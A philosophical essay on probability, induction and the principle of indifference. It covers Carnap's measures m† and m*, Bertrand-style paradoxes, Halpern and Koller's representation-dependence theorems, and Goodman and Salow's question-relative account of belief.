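In both the computer example and the 100 fair flips, the agent can't disregard any world, even though some propositions that go beyond her evidence are almost certain. The theory fails in both cases because it ranks worlds one at a time. Ten billion improbable worlds together make it nearly certain that the computer will turn on, but each of them ranks below the world where the screen stays blank. The sequences with 40 to 60 heads make up about 96.5 per cent of all sequences, but each of them ranks the same as the sequence of 100 heads.

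The two failures have different sources. The computer's case depends on an uneven refinement, which splits the world in which the computer turns on and leaves the other whole. Merging the ten billion worlds again restores the right ranking. The sequences of 100 flips can be built from a single undivided world by even refinements, the kind that left Ida's ranking intact, because each added flip splits every world into two equally probable halves. A theorist who prohibited uneven refinements would therefore still face the ties. Reasonable beliefs about the flips seem to require an uneven grouping that breaks these ties, such as sorting the sequences by their number of heads, which puts one sequence in one cell and about 10²⁹ in another.

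A different belief rule that still compares single worlds may not help with ties. Douven and Rott note that when all worlds are equally probable, neither Lin and Kelly's rule nor one that Hannes Leitgeb defends yields any uncertain beliefs. Lowering the threshold t does not help either. For the flips, every t above zero gives the same result. For the computer, nothing changes until t falls to 0.00001, and then the owner believes that it will not turn on.

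## Can one learn from experience if all worlds start out equally probable?

When all the worlds are equally probable, as the possible sequences of 100 fair coin flips are, the observer's probabilities are still informative, and a theorist can use them by grouping the sequences differently.

A more serious problem is that equal probabilities can prevent an observer from learning from experience. Suppose she has no idea how the coin is weighted, and gives every sequence the same probability because she knows of no reason to favour any. The coin then lands heads ninety-nine times in a row. Her probability for heads on the hundredth and last flip is still 1/2, as it would have been after ninety-nine tails. Regrouping the worlds won't help her, because it doesn't change the probability of any proposition. Any rule that requires beliefs to be highly probable will therefore prevent her from believing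 that the last flip will land heads.

Someone can fail to learn from experience even when her ordering of worlds isn't flat. Ida's worlds have a sensible ranking, but when the first flip of her bent coin lands heads, her probability for heads on the second stays at 0.9. This is correct because she already knows how the coin is weighted. Likewise, an observer who is certain that her coin is fair should stay at 1/2 after ninety-nine heads. But someone who doesn't know the weighting and hopes to discover it from the flips will never do so if she starts with the same probabilities as either of them.

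### Equal weight on every world

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap explained this difficulty in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). He was looking for a suitable prior, a probability distribution that doesn't yet take any observations into account. He described worlds in a simple formal language with names for objects and predicates for their properties. A "state description" in this language specifies which of these properties each object has. State descriptions are the possible worlds of Carnap's model.

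If three objects are each either F or not F (written N), there are eight possible worlds, from FFF to NNN. Before anyone has examined the objects, there seems to be no reason to think one world less probable than another, so it is natural to give each a probability of 1/8. Carnap later called this measure m† ("m-dagger"). He thought Ludwig Wittgenstein had meant the same measure in his *Tractatus* but had not examined its consequences.

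Suppose the first two objects turn out to be F. Only FFF and FFN remain, and the probability that the third object is F is

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2

If the first two objects had been FN, NF or NN, two equally probable worlds would again have remained, one where the third object is F and one where it is N. However many objects there are, examining all but one leaves two worlds that differ only in the last object. In Carnap's example, 100 of 101 objects have been examined. The probability that the last one is F is 1/2 whether 100, 50 or none of the others were F. He wrote that adopting this measure would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

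The measure m† gives the same probabilities as certainty that a separate flip of a fair coin decides whether each object is F. Someone who adopts it for 100 objects is therefore confident, before examining any of them, that between 40 and 60 are F, so m† is not a neutral expression of ignorance.

### Equal weight on every total

Carnap preferred a measure he called m*, which assigns equal weights in two stages. A "structure description" specifies how many objects are F but not which ones. With three objects there are four structure descriptions, and m* gives each a probability of 1/4. It then divides each 1/4 equally among the worlds that fit the description.

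| How many are F | Worlds | Each world under m† | Each world under m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | FFF | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two | FFN, FNF, NFF | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One | FNN, NFN, NNF | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| None | NNN | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If the first two objects are F, the remaining worlds are again FFF and FFN, but FFF is now three times as probable as FFN. The probability that the third object is F is therefore

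(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

The probability that the next object is F was 1/2 before any observations and 2/3 after the first F. If the first object had been F and the second had not, it would have gone back to 1/2.

To find the general formula, suppose that n objects have all been F and one more remains. The number of Fs among these n + 1 objects could be anything from 0 to n + 1, so there are n + 2 structure descriptions, each with a probability of 1/(n + 2). Only one world makes all the objects F, and it gets the whole of its share. There are n + 1 worlds with exactly one object that is not F, and they divide their share between them. The world in which only the last object is not F therefore has a probability of 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The all-F world is n + 1 times as probable as this one, and no other world fits the observations, so

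P(the next object is F | n objects so far, all F) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten Fs in a row, this is 11/12. The formula is known as the rule of succession, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it long before Carnap. It also holds when more objects remain to be examined because, as Carnap notes, adding objects doesn't change the probability m* assigns to a statement about particular named objects.

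The choice of measure affects beliefs as well as probabilities. Suppose worlds are ranked by probability and the threshold is 0.75. Someone who starts from m* and observes two Fs may discard FFN and believe that the third object is F. Someone who starts from m† and makes the same observations is left with two equally probable worlds, and so has no belief about the third object at any threshold.

Both measures treat some set of possibilities as equally probable. If worlds were distinguished only by how many objects are F, they would all be equally probable under m*, and so equally plausible, even though m* allows learning. Whether someone can learn from experience therefore depends on which possibilities she treats as equally probable.

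### Carnap's reasons for m*

Carnap first required that inductive logic, like deductive logic, treat all individuals alike. The probability that the next object is F may depend on how many objects so far have been F, but not on which ones. He thought this requirement compelling, but m† satisfies it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, this symmetry and Carnap's other basic axioms guarantee that observing an F never makes the next object less likely to be F, but not that it makes the next object more likely to be F.

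To get m*, one must also give the structure descriptions equal weight, and Carnap was much more cautious about this step. He thought it invalid to argue for it, as an earlier theorist might have, from the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities between which one has no reason to choose. His objection was that structure descriptions differ conspicuously in their logical features. He noted that m* has a simple definition, but he didn't think this was sufficient, and he held that the choice could be justified "only by the consequences".

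He accepted part of the principle of indifference. *Inductive Logic and Science* (1953) defends its basic idea against the charge that it extracts facts from ignorance. He argued that calling two possibilities equally probable means only that the evidence bears on them symmetrically. But this doesn't help much in choosing between m† and m*. A person with no evidence has none favoring one world over another or one total over another, and she can't make both the worlds and the totals equally probable.

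There is also a problem with how m* depends on the language. Suppose the language has a second property, G, which nobody has checked. Each object now has one of four combinations of properties, two of which include F. When s objects have been examined and s_F of them were F, Carnap's general rule gives the next object a probability of

(s_F + w)/(s + k)

of being F, where k is the number of combinations and w the number that include F. With F alone, w is 1 and k is 2, so two Fs in a row give 3/4. With G added, w is 2 and k is 4, and the same two Fs give only 4/6, or 2/3. As *Descriptive completeness and inductive methods* reports, the philosopher Wesley Salmon showed that m* and related measures yield incompatible results of this kind, although that paper doesn't consider this a good reason to reject them.

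Refining a given distribution never changes the probability of an old proposition. But here the modeller derives the distribution from the list of possibilities, so lengthening the list changes the probability that the next object is F. Carnap at first required the language to be able to express every qualitative attribute of the objects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, he later required instead that adding new families of predicates leave existing degrees of support unchanged.

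### The continuum of inductive methods

By 1952, Carnap was treating m* as one option among infinitely many. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, he introduced a parameter λ (lambda), which is zero or more and measures how slowly a person lets observations override the starting probabilities. With the single property F, the probability that the next object is F becomes

(s_F + λ/2)/(s + λ)

One can think of λ as the weight given to imaginary earlier observations, half of which were F. The table gives the probability that the next object is F after an unbroken run of Fs.

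| λ | After 2 Fs | After 10 Fs | After 100 Fs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (the measure m*) | 0.75 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.75 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.545 |
| Infinite (the measure m†) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting λ to zero means projecting the observed frequency, so if the only object observed so far is F, it is certain that the next one will be F. Carnap found this implausible for small samples. For values of λ between the two extremes, he compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner may exchange if it proves unsatisfactory. He later moved away from this view and gave more weight to theoretical reasons.

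Choosing m* over m† because m* lets people learn from experience is circular, since it already assumes that examined objects are a guide to unexamined ones. Someone who doubts that assumption won't count the result of 3/4 in favour of m*. Wanting to learn also doesn't single out m*, because infinitely many other measures allow learning too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out.

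This argument seems right against anyone who hoped to refute scepticism about induction by logic alone. But Carnap thought a proof that inductive reasoning must succeed was neither possible nor needed. He wanted to state exactly the rules that people already follow. He also accepted that for any two inductive methods, each does better than the other in some worlds. The sceptic can't present m† as the position of someone who assumes nothing, because a person who uses it is almost certain that about half of a large collection is F, and no sample will change her expectations about the rest.

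A different objection is that people using these methods learn too little about general laws. Under m*, if n objects have all been F, the probability that all N objects in the world are F is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After 100 Fs in a world of a million objects, this is only about 0.0001, although the next object has a probability of 0.99 of being F. In an infinite world, the probability that all objects are F is zero however many Fs anyone observes, and the same is true for every positive λ. Carnap replied that the probability of the next instance is what matters in practice, which may be enough for someone placing bets but does not support a scientist's belief in the law.

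### The random-worlds method

The computer scientists Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, adopted equal weights on worlds deliberately. They were designing a method that lets an artificial reasoner turn a body of knowledge into degrees of belief, and they called it random worlds. It has four steps:

1. Put everything the agent knows into a knowledge base.
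2. List every way of interpreting the agent's vocabulary over a domain of N individuals, and count each as one world, with the same probability as every other.
3. Discard the worlds that conflict with the knowledge base. The degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which it is true.
4. Since N is usually large but unknown, take the value this fraction approaches as N grows.

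They give the worlds equal weight on the grounds that any information favouring one world over another should already be in the knowledge base. The method works well for reasoning from a population to one of its members. Suppose a doctor knows that about 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. In the worlds consistent with this knowledge, about 80 per cent of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, and nothing distinguishes Eric from the other jaundiced patients, so the doctor's degree of belief that he has hepatitis is 0.8.

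Suppose the doctor's knowledge base instead contained the fact that 90 per cent of a sample of birds can fly. One might hope for a degree of belief close to 0.9 that a bird outside the sample can fly, but the method gives 1/2. Every way of dividing the other birds into those that can fly and those that cannot is equally compatible with the sample, and a given bird can fly in half of them. m† has the same problem, and Bacchus and colleagues note that Carnap apparently lost his enthusiasm for his own version of the method because of it.

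They also describe how the results depend on vocabulary. If the only predicate is "white" and the agent knows nothing, the probability that an object is white is 1/2. If the language also has "red" and "blue", and the agent knows that every non-white object is exactly one of these, the probability falls to 1/3.

Bacchus and colleagues consider several remedies for the failure to learn. The agent could add a statement about her own confidence to the knowledge base, for instance that the sample is probably representative. She could then use the sample, but only after deciding for herself that it was a good guide. Another remedy is a variant called random propensities, which assumes that birds have some unknown propensity to fly and initially treats all its possible values as equally probable. Each flying bird is then evidence of a high propensity, and so makes it more probable that other birds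 fly. For a single property, this variant gives the same probabilities as m*.

However, an agent using this variant learns even from unrepresentative groups. Given only that all giraffes are tall, it would conclude that almost everything is tall. Bacchus and colleagues suggest that a better representation would take account of why individuals resemble one another. A tall giraffe is evidence about giraffes' genes, so it should affect expectations about other giraffes much more than expectations about animals in general.

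### A coin that may have two heads

A person can also learn by taking seriously from the start the hypothesis that there is a pattern. Bacon (2018), in *Inductive Knowledge*, describes a world where emeralds are green or blue at random and all happen to be green. An observer there who has seen 100 green emeralds is in no position to infer that the next will be green. Bacon contrasts this with a world where it is a law that emeralds are green. If an observer there starts out regarding both a law and a random distribution as possible, it seems that she should be able to learn that there is a law by seeing enough green emeralds.

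Goodman and Salow take a simple model of such learning, called Heading for Heads, from the 2014 paper by Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne. A bag contains one fair coin and one double-headed coin. Someone takes out a coin without looking and flips it 100 times. The world with the double-headed coin has a prior probability of 1/2. The other half is divided equally among the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences that the fair coin could produce, so each has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰¹.

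Now suppose the coin lands heads every time. Two worlds remain, one with each coin, and the probability that the coin is fair is

2⁻¹⁰¹ / (2⁻¹ + 2⁻¹⁰¹) = 1/(2¹⁰⁰ + 1)

This is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹. Far fewer flips would have persuaded her. After seven heads, the probability that the coin is fair is only 1/129, or less than 1 per cent. A single tail would have shown that it was fair, leaving her nothing more to learn about it.

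The case also bears on a puzzle that Bacon raises. It seems that before looking at any emeralds, one can't know that they won't all be green by fluke. It also seems that if one can't rule out such a fluke beforehand, one can't rule it out after seeing green emeralds, since the fluke would produce them too. If both claims are true, one can't learn that there is a law.

Goodman and Salow accept the first claim for the coin case but reject the second. Before the flips, only the world with the double-headed coin is more probable than the one in which the fair coin lands heads 100 times. The double-headed coin has a probability of 1/2, far below their threshold of 0.99999999 for this case, so the person can't disregard the fluke. Seeing 100 heads doesn't change the ratio of the two worlds' probabilities, but it rules out all the other sequences. The double-headed coin's probability then exceeds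 the threshold, so she can disregard the fluke.

The double-headed coin's prior need not be 1/2. If it had been one in a billion, that coin would still have been more than 10²¹ times as probable as the fair one after 100 heads. But if she had given all 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 worlds equal probability, the double-headed coin would have started at about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and after 100 heads the two remaining worlds would each have had probability 1/2. She has a good reason not to do this, because she took one of two coins from a bag without looking, which makes the coins equally probable, not the worlds. Someone who has not yet examined any emeralds has no comparable information about how emeralds get their colours.

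## Is there one right way to divide up the possibilities?

The evidence rarely shows which possibilities are equally probable as clearly as it did for the two coins in the bag, but we might still be able to identify the right partition by reason alone. The dependence on partitions would then be harmless, because a person could spread her prior probability evenly over the cells of that partition, rank the same cells for plausibility, and dismiss the results from every other partition as mistakes.

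### The cube factory

Under the principle of indifference, we usually give equal probability to equal intervals of a quantity when we have no reason to favour any value over another. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, shows how this goes wrong using the example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges at most 2 cm long. What is the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm long?

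| Quantity | Possible values | Values that fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A cube has an edge of at most 1 cm exactly when its volume is at most 1 cm³, so these are three answers to one question. They differ because squaring and cubing turn equal intervals into unequal ones. The intervals from 0 to 1 cm and from 1 to 2 cm are equally long, but the corresponding volumes run from 0 to 1 cm³ and from 1 to 8 cm³.

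The example derives from a series of paradoxes that Joseph Bertrand published at the end of the nineteenth century. In the best known, someone draws a random chord of a circle, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is evenly distributed, 1/3 if its endpoints are evenly distributed around the circumference, and 1/4 if its midpoint is evenly distributed over the disc.

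Most commentators replied that such problems are badly posed, because nobody has said which quantity is evenly distributed. Van Fraassen thinks this reply abandons the principle of indifference, which was meant for cases where we lack that information. Anyone defending the principle has to say which possibilities should get equal probability. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, says that propositions similar in a certain respect should get equal prior probability, and that the hard part is explaining what that respect is.

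### Indivisible alternatives

The economist John Maynard Keynes tried to do this in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) by restricting the principle to alternatives that can't be split into further alternatives of the same kind.

The restriction handles some cases well. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2009) imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. If we divide the possibilities into single cards, the probability that it is the four of clubs is 1/52, which is the sensible answer. A coarser division gives a different answer. Suppose we reason that the card is a three, a four or something else, which gives a four a probability of 1/3, and that a four either is or isn't a club. The four of clubs then gets 1/6, because we have treated "something else" and "not a club" as single possibilities when each covers several cards.

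It doesn't help with the cubes, because every range of lengths can be divided into smaller ones. Single lengths are indivisible, but each has a probability of zero on all three distributions and corresponds to exactly one area and one volume, so they don't favour any of the three quantities.

Even when alternatives are indivisible, giving them equal probability can be a mistake. If an unfamiliar process produces A or B on every trial, the indivisible alternatives are the complete sequences of results. Giving each sequence the same probability yields Carnap's measure m†, which makes it impossible to learn from experience. Huemer lists Keynes among the philosophers who endorsed this distribution.

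A possible world complete in every detail is the best candidate for an indivisible alternative. Peter van Inwagen's argument that an empty world is as improbable as anything can be assumes that such complete worlds are equally probable. According to Wilburn, van Inwagen defends this assumption by treating reality as an isolated system, which nothing outside it can influence. A complete world includes every fact, so nothing outside the worlds could make one more probable than another, and he infers that they are all equally probable.

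The argument then depends entirely on counting infinitely many inhabited worlds against a single empty one. If we divided the possibilities only into "something exists" and "nothing exists", indifference would give each a probability of 1/2. If worlds could differ in probability, the number of inhabited ones wouldn't matter, since the empty world might have half the total probability while the others shared the rest. Van Inwagen's premises also make every inhabited world, including ours, as improbable as the empty one.

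Wilburn's main criticism is that van Inwagen individuates worlds in two incompatible ways, but he also doubts that isolation would make worlds equally probable. If nothing outside the worlds determines their probabilities, nothing outside them makes those probabilities equal. Equality is one assignment among many, so van Inwagen needs a reason to treat it as the default.

### Symmetry

In 1973 the physicist E. T. Jaynes defended a more sophisticated version of indifference, which applies to problems instead of possibilities. If a change to a problem, such as moving or enlarging the circle in Bertrand's puzzle, seems to leave it essentially the same, the answer should stay the same too. Jaynes showed that only one distribution of chords satisfies this requirement, and it gives the answer 1/2.

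An older problem from the French naturalist Buffon shows the method at its best. Someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If the needle's position and angle are both evenly distributed, the probability that it touches a line is 1/π, or about 0.318, and van Fraassen reports that experiments agree very well with this figure. One could instead assume that the distance between the needle's ends, measured at right angles to the lines, is evenly distributed, which would give 1/4. But if that distance is evenly distributed for one set of lines, it isn't for lines drawn at an angle of 30 degrees to them. Since the orientation of the lines shouldn't matter, we can reject 1/4 without an experiment.

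The method also makes some progress with the cubes. If the unit of measurement is irrelevant, the weight of a range should depend only on the ratio between its ends, so that 1 to 2 cm gets the same weight as 2 to 4 cm. Weights proportional to the logarithm of this ratio are the only ones that work. Now take a cube whose edge is between 1 and 3 cm long. The probability that its edge is at most 2 cm long is

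log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63

In terms of area, the probability that a face measuring between 1 and 9 cm² measures at most 4 cm² is log 4 / log 9. Volume gives log 8 / log 27, and both are the same number as before. Van Fraassen counts this as a real success, but it doesn't answer his original question, because the range there starts at zero. Between 0 and 1 cm there are infinitely many ranges whose upper end is twice the lower, and since they all get equal weight, their total is infinite.

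Richard von Mises's example of wine and water is harder. Someone has mixed water and wine in a glass, using no less than 1 cc of each and 10 cc in all. How probable is it that there are at least 5 cc of water? The unit seems as irrelevant here as before, so we can use logarithmic weights again:

- Applied to the amount of water, they give log(9/5) / log 9, or about 0.27.
- Applied to the amount of wine, they give log 5 / log 9, or about 0.73.
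- Applied to the ratio of wine to water, they give 1/2.

Van Fraassen, who takes this objection from Peter Milne, explains that the quantities are related by both addition and multiplication, and that no distribution respects both relations in the required way. Jaynes admitted that the ambiguity remained in this case.

The method also has a more general limitation, because to use it we must first decide which changes leave a problem essentially the same, and this is already an assumption about the situation. Such an assumption seems safe when someone drops a needle on a floor without aiming, but we have none to start from when a glass has been filled in some unknown way.

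### What explains what

Huemer proposes to apply indifference to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. Causes come before their effects, for example, and parts before the wholes they make up. In one of his cases, someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Indifference about the lamp gives red a probability of 1/2, while indifference about the marble gives it 1/3. The second answer seems clearly right, and Huemer says this is because the marble determines the state of the lamp, not the other way round.

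Huemer also applies the proposal to a puzzle with the same structure as the cube factory. Sue drives 100 miles, taking between one and two hours. The probability that she took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over the duration of her trip, but 2/3 if we spread it evenly over her average speed, which was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. He chooses 2/3, because her speed explains how long the trip took.

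He mainly argues against scepticism about induction. A process that produces A or B presumably has some objective chance of producing A, and this chance helps explain the sequence of results. If we spread probability evenly over the possible chances instead of over the sequences, we get the rule of succession. After 98 As in a row, this rule gives a probability of 0.99 that the next result is A. On this view, Carnap's m* gives the right results for such a process and m† gives the wrong ones.

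The argument does not work for followers of David Hume, who hold that laws of nature and chances merely summarise what happens. On their view, the events explain the laws, so under Huemer's rule they must give the sequences equal weight and learn nothing. Huemer considers this a reason to reject their view.

The rule also does not tell us how to divide up the possibilities once we have reached the most basic level. If we spread probability evenly over the possible chances of A, a chance of exactly 1 has a probability of zero, so no amount of evidence could support a law that the process always produces A. Huemer considers assigning a probability of 1/4 to the hypothesis that A is necessary, 1/4 to the hypothesis that it is impossible, and 1/2 to all the chances in between. After 97 As in a row, the law that every result is A then has a probability of 98 per cent. But after a single A, the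 probability that the next result is A is already 5/6, which he finds scarcely believable.

Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, argues that indifference favours the sceptic. Huemer's calculation assumes that the chance of A stays the same over time, which a sceptic has no reason to grant. Huemer had replied that a small probability of a constant chance is enough. For example, the hypothesis of a constant chance might have a probability of 0.01, with every result like the flip of a fair coin if it is false. After twenty As in a row, the next result would then be A with a probability of about 0.95, because such a run is very improbable without a constant chance.

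Smithson answers by splitting the alternatives differently:

1. The chance of A is constant.
2. The chance of A is constant until the last observation so far, and zero from then on.
3. Neither of these is true.

The first two hypotheses predict the observed As equally well, so the observations can't favour one over the other. If both have a prior probability of 0.01, then after twenty As the probability that the next result is A is only about 0.48. This probability approaches 1/2 as the run gets longer.

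The second hypothesis looks contrived, so Smithson seeks a principled way to exclude it. He suggests applying indifference only to the most specific hypotheses at a given level of explanation, or to groups containing equally many of them. This rules out treating "the three of clubs" and "any other card" as equally probable. But the most specific hypotheses about chances specify the chance of A at every moment, and very few of them keep it constant. However the chance has behaved so far, the hypotheses that next put it above 1/2 are balanced by those that put it below. Spreading probability evenly over all these hypotheses therefore again prevents learning.

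Smithson's constraint is close to Keynes's restriction, and it gives the same result as assigning equal weights to sequences. Huemer can reject the constraint and insist that the hypothesis of a constant chance is special and deserves more weight than its share of the possibilities. That seems reasonable, but it is a preference for uniformity, the very thing indifference was supposed to justify.

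Smithson has a second objection, which doesn't depend on scepticism. Suppose laws of nature are deterministic, probabilistic or mere summaries in Hume's sense. We could give each view a probability of 1/3, or we could split the probability evenly between Hume's view and its denial, leaving 1/4 for each of the other two. Neither division is more basic in the order of explanation. Smithson also doubts that Huemer's rule settles the case of the cube factory. We aren't told how the factory makes its cubes. If it cuts them to a chosen length, the length explains the volume, but if it pours a measured volume of molten iron into adjustable moulds, the volume explains the length.

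### Natural properties

Perhaps the right partition is the one that divides worlds by their natural properties. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others. The perfectly natural ones are fundamental, and everything else about the world depends on them. The properties in a finished fundamental physics are plausible candidates for perfectly natural properties.

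Bradley (2020) argues in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors* that more natural hypotheses should get higher prior probabilities. To see why one might want such a rule, suppose there are just two emeralds, each green or blue. Carnap's m* gives a probability of 1/3 to both being green, 1/3 to both being blue, and 1/6 to each mixed case. If the first emerald turns out to be green, the second is green with probability 2/3.

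We can also describe the emeralds in a vocabulary based on one that Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and discovered first, or blue and discovered second, and "bleen" if it is blue and discovered first, or green and discovered second. The emeralds now count as uniform when both are grue, that is, when the first is green and the second blue. If we apply m* to grue and bleen, a green first emerald lowers the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 1/3. The two calculations have the same form, so we need some other reason to prefer green to grue, and Bradley's is that green is more natural.

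Carnap came to hold a rival view, that green is preferable because it is basic to human perception. Bradley objects that this makes prior probabilities too subjective. If someone suddenly grew receptors for infrared light, her most basic concepts would change, but it's hard to see why her prior expectations about the world should change with them. Lewis's theory of mind assumes that it is more reasonable to believe that emeralds are green than that they are grue, but according to Bradley, Lewis never defended this assumption.

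Naturalness is a good reason to disregard grue, but it doesn't single out one partition. Someone who gives equal weight to all four combinations of green and blue uses the same natural properties as someone who follows m*, yet she learns nothing about the second emerald from the first. To get the right result, Bradley's rule must favour uniform hypotheses as well as natural vocabulary. The rule also gives no way to compare worlds with different fundamental properties, such as a Newtonian world and a quantum one, as Bradley acknowledges.

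The most natural partition might be among the least useful for ranking worlds by plausibility. A description in terms of fundamental physics would distinguish worlds by the state of every particle. We have no reason to expect this to split the worlds where a computer turns on in the same proportions as those where it doesn't, so the owner's belief that it will turn on could disappear again.

### A theorem about representation

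In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, the computer scientists Halpern and Koller prove that any method of a certain general kind faces a difficulty similar to the one that makes these proposals fail, so a more ingenious method of that kind would face it too.

Their methods start from a knowledge base, a set of constraints on probabilities such as "a bird can fly with a probability of at least 0.9". Each method selects one or more of the probability distributions that satisfy the constraints, if any do, and infers whatever is true in all those selected. The most cautious method selects every such distribution, so it infers only what the constraints entail. Maximum entropy, a less cautious method, selects the most even distribution that the constraints allow, so without any constraints it gives every state the same probability.

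A change of representation translates propositions about one set of states into propositions about another. For example, it might replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green". The translation must preserve "or" and "not", and it must be faithful, meaning that one proposition entails another exactly when its translation entails the other's translation. A method is representation independent if, under every faithful translation, it infers a conclusion from a knowledge base exactly when it infers the translated conclusion from the translated knowledge base. Halpern and Koller assume that the method covers sets of states of every finite size from two upwards, and that if it covers two sets, it also covers the set of all combinations of one state from each.

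They prove two main results about such methods:

- Suppose the knowledge base says only that some proposition T is certain. A representation-independent method can then infer almost nothing beyond what T entails. If T neither entails nor rules out a proposition S, the most it can infer about S is that its probability is strictly between 0 and 1.
- Suppose a method accepts as input any constraint that puts the probability of a proposition between two bounds. Suppose also that, when its knowledge base concerns only one subject, it treats propositions about that subject as probabilistically independent of propositions about any other. Such a method is not representation independent.

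A simple case shows why the first result holds. Suppose that a method, given no information, assigns "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Let there be four states: red, blue, green and colourless. Translating "colourful" as "red", and "not colourful" as "blue, green or colourless", is faithful, so red must also have probability α, and likewise blue and green. Since only one state can hold at a time, "red, blue or green" has probability 3α. But this is also a faithful translation of "colourful", so its probability must be α. Then 3α = α, so α = 0, which contradicts the assumption that α is greater than 0.

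A representation-independent method therefore cannot derive definite probabilities from ignorance. It also cannot assume independence by default, and that assumption is what lets a reasoner ignore that a bird is red when judging whether it can fly.

The results don't rule out every bold method. Halpern and Koller describe a representation-independent one that strengthens "at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3", but it is hard to imagine why anyone would use it. They also consider a stricter requirement, robustness. A robust method keeps its conclusions about one subject when constraints are added that link that subject to another, provided that these constraints entail nothing new about the first. Suppose a robust method accepts constraints of the kind just described, accepts the combination of any two knowledge bases it accepts, and still accepts a knowledge base after a further subject is added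 to the states. Then, whatever the knowledge base, the method can infer essentially nothing beyond what the constraints entail.

Someone who believes in a privileged partition can accept all of this. The proof treats "red" and "colourful" as interchangeable, but she will say that they differ because "colourful" covers several colours and "red" only one. The theorem shows that she needs some such distinction to get definite probabilities out of ignorance, but it doesn't refute her. Halpern and Koller recommend a compromise, in which a method need only be unaffected by the changes of representation that its user considers reasonable. Maximum entropy, for instance, is unaffected by changes that split every state into the same number of parts.

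They are somewhat uneasy about relying on the user's choice of representation. Two agents might have different sensors, one for temperature and motion and the other for colour and distance. Before either has observed anything, it would be odd for them to disagree about how far away a tree is merely because their sensors lead them to describe the world differently.

### Where a settled prior helps

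Halpern and Koller's results apply to people who try to derive probabilities from a description of what they know. A Bayesian who already has a prior doesn't have this problem. If she has a definite view about where an object is likely to be, she can express it in different coordinate systems without changing any of the probabilities, and the versions will still agree after she conditions on new evidence. Similarly, if a factory's records show that the edge lengths of its cubes are evenly distributed between 0 and 2 cm, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2, and so is the probability that its volume is at most 1 cm³.

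An inspector at this factory still has to decide which cells to rank for plausibility. If she divides the possible edge lengths into eight equal ranges of 0.25 cm, each has a probability of 1/8, so they all tie and she can't believe anything about the size of the next cube. If she instead divides the possible volumes into eight equal ranges of 1 cm³, the lowest has a probability of 0.5, the next about 0.13, and the rest progressively less. The six lowest have a total probability of about 0.91, so at a threshold of 0.9 she believes that the next cube will have a volume of at most 6 cm³, and hence an edge of at most about 1.82 cm. This proposition has the same probability under both partitions, but she believes it only if she ranks volumes.

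A privileged partition of the kind defenders of indifference look for would not help her. If she spreads her prior evenly over its cells, none of them is more probable than any other. Evidence that only rules out some cells leaves the rest equally probable, so if she also ranks these cells for plausibility, she can never believe more than her evidence entails.

Goodman and Salow therefore make the prior and the question separate parts of their models, so that a theorist can change either without changing the other.

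## Does ranking the answers to a question, rather than worlds, solve the problem?

Goodman and Salow derive plausibility from probability and use a threshold, as the simple theory does, but they compare the answers to a question instead of single worlds. On their account, a person believes things only relative to a question.

### The question-relative definition

As before, we start with a set of worlds, a prior over them, a threshold t and some evidence E. We now also choose a question Q, which is a partition of the worlds. To find what the person believes relative to Q:

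1. Condition the prior on E, which removes every world that the evidence rules out.
2. For each remaining world w, find the cell of Q that contains it. This cell, written [w]_Q, is the answer to Q that is true in w.
3. Assign w the probability of that answer, P([w]_Q | E), which Goodman and Salow call the "likeliness" of w.
4. Rank the worlds by their likeliness.
5. Discard a world if the answers more probable than its own have a total probability of at least t. The person believes whatever holds in all the worlds that remain.

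A world w therefore stays in exactly when

P(answers more probable than [w]_Q | E) < t

Only the third step is new. The simple theory assigned each world its own probability, so it is the special case in which every cell of Q contains a single world. In practice, one can add up the probabilities of the answers from the top down, as the simple theory did with worlds. The person believes only what follows from her evidence and the claim that the true answer is among those included.

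Choosing a question Q leaves the probability of every proposition unchanged because, unlike evidence, it rules out no worlds. It only determines which worlds rank together, because two worlds in which Q has the same answer always have the same likeliness.

### The computer and the hundred flips again

The question "Will the computer turn on?" has two answers, "yes" with probability 0.99999 and "no" with probability 0.00001. At t = 0.99, "yes" reaches the threshold by itself, so the owner believes that her computer will turn on. Each of the ten billion worlds in which it does is still as improbable as before, but now ranks above the blank-screen world because it has the likeliness of the answer "yes".

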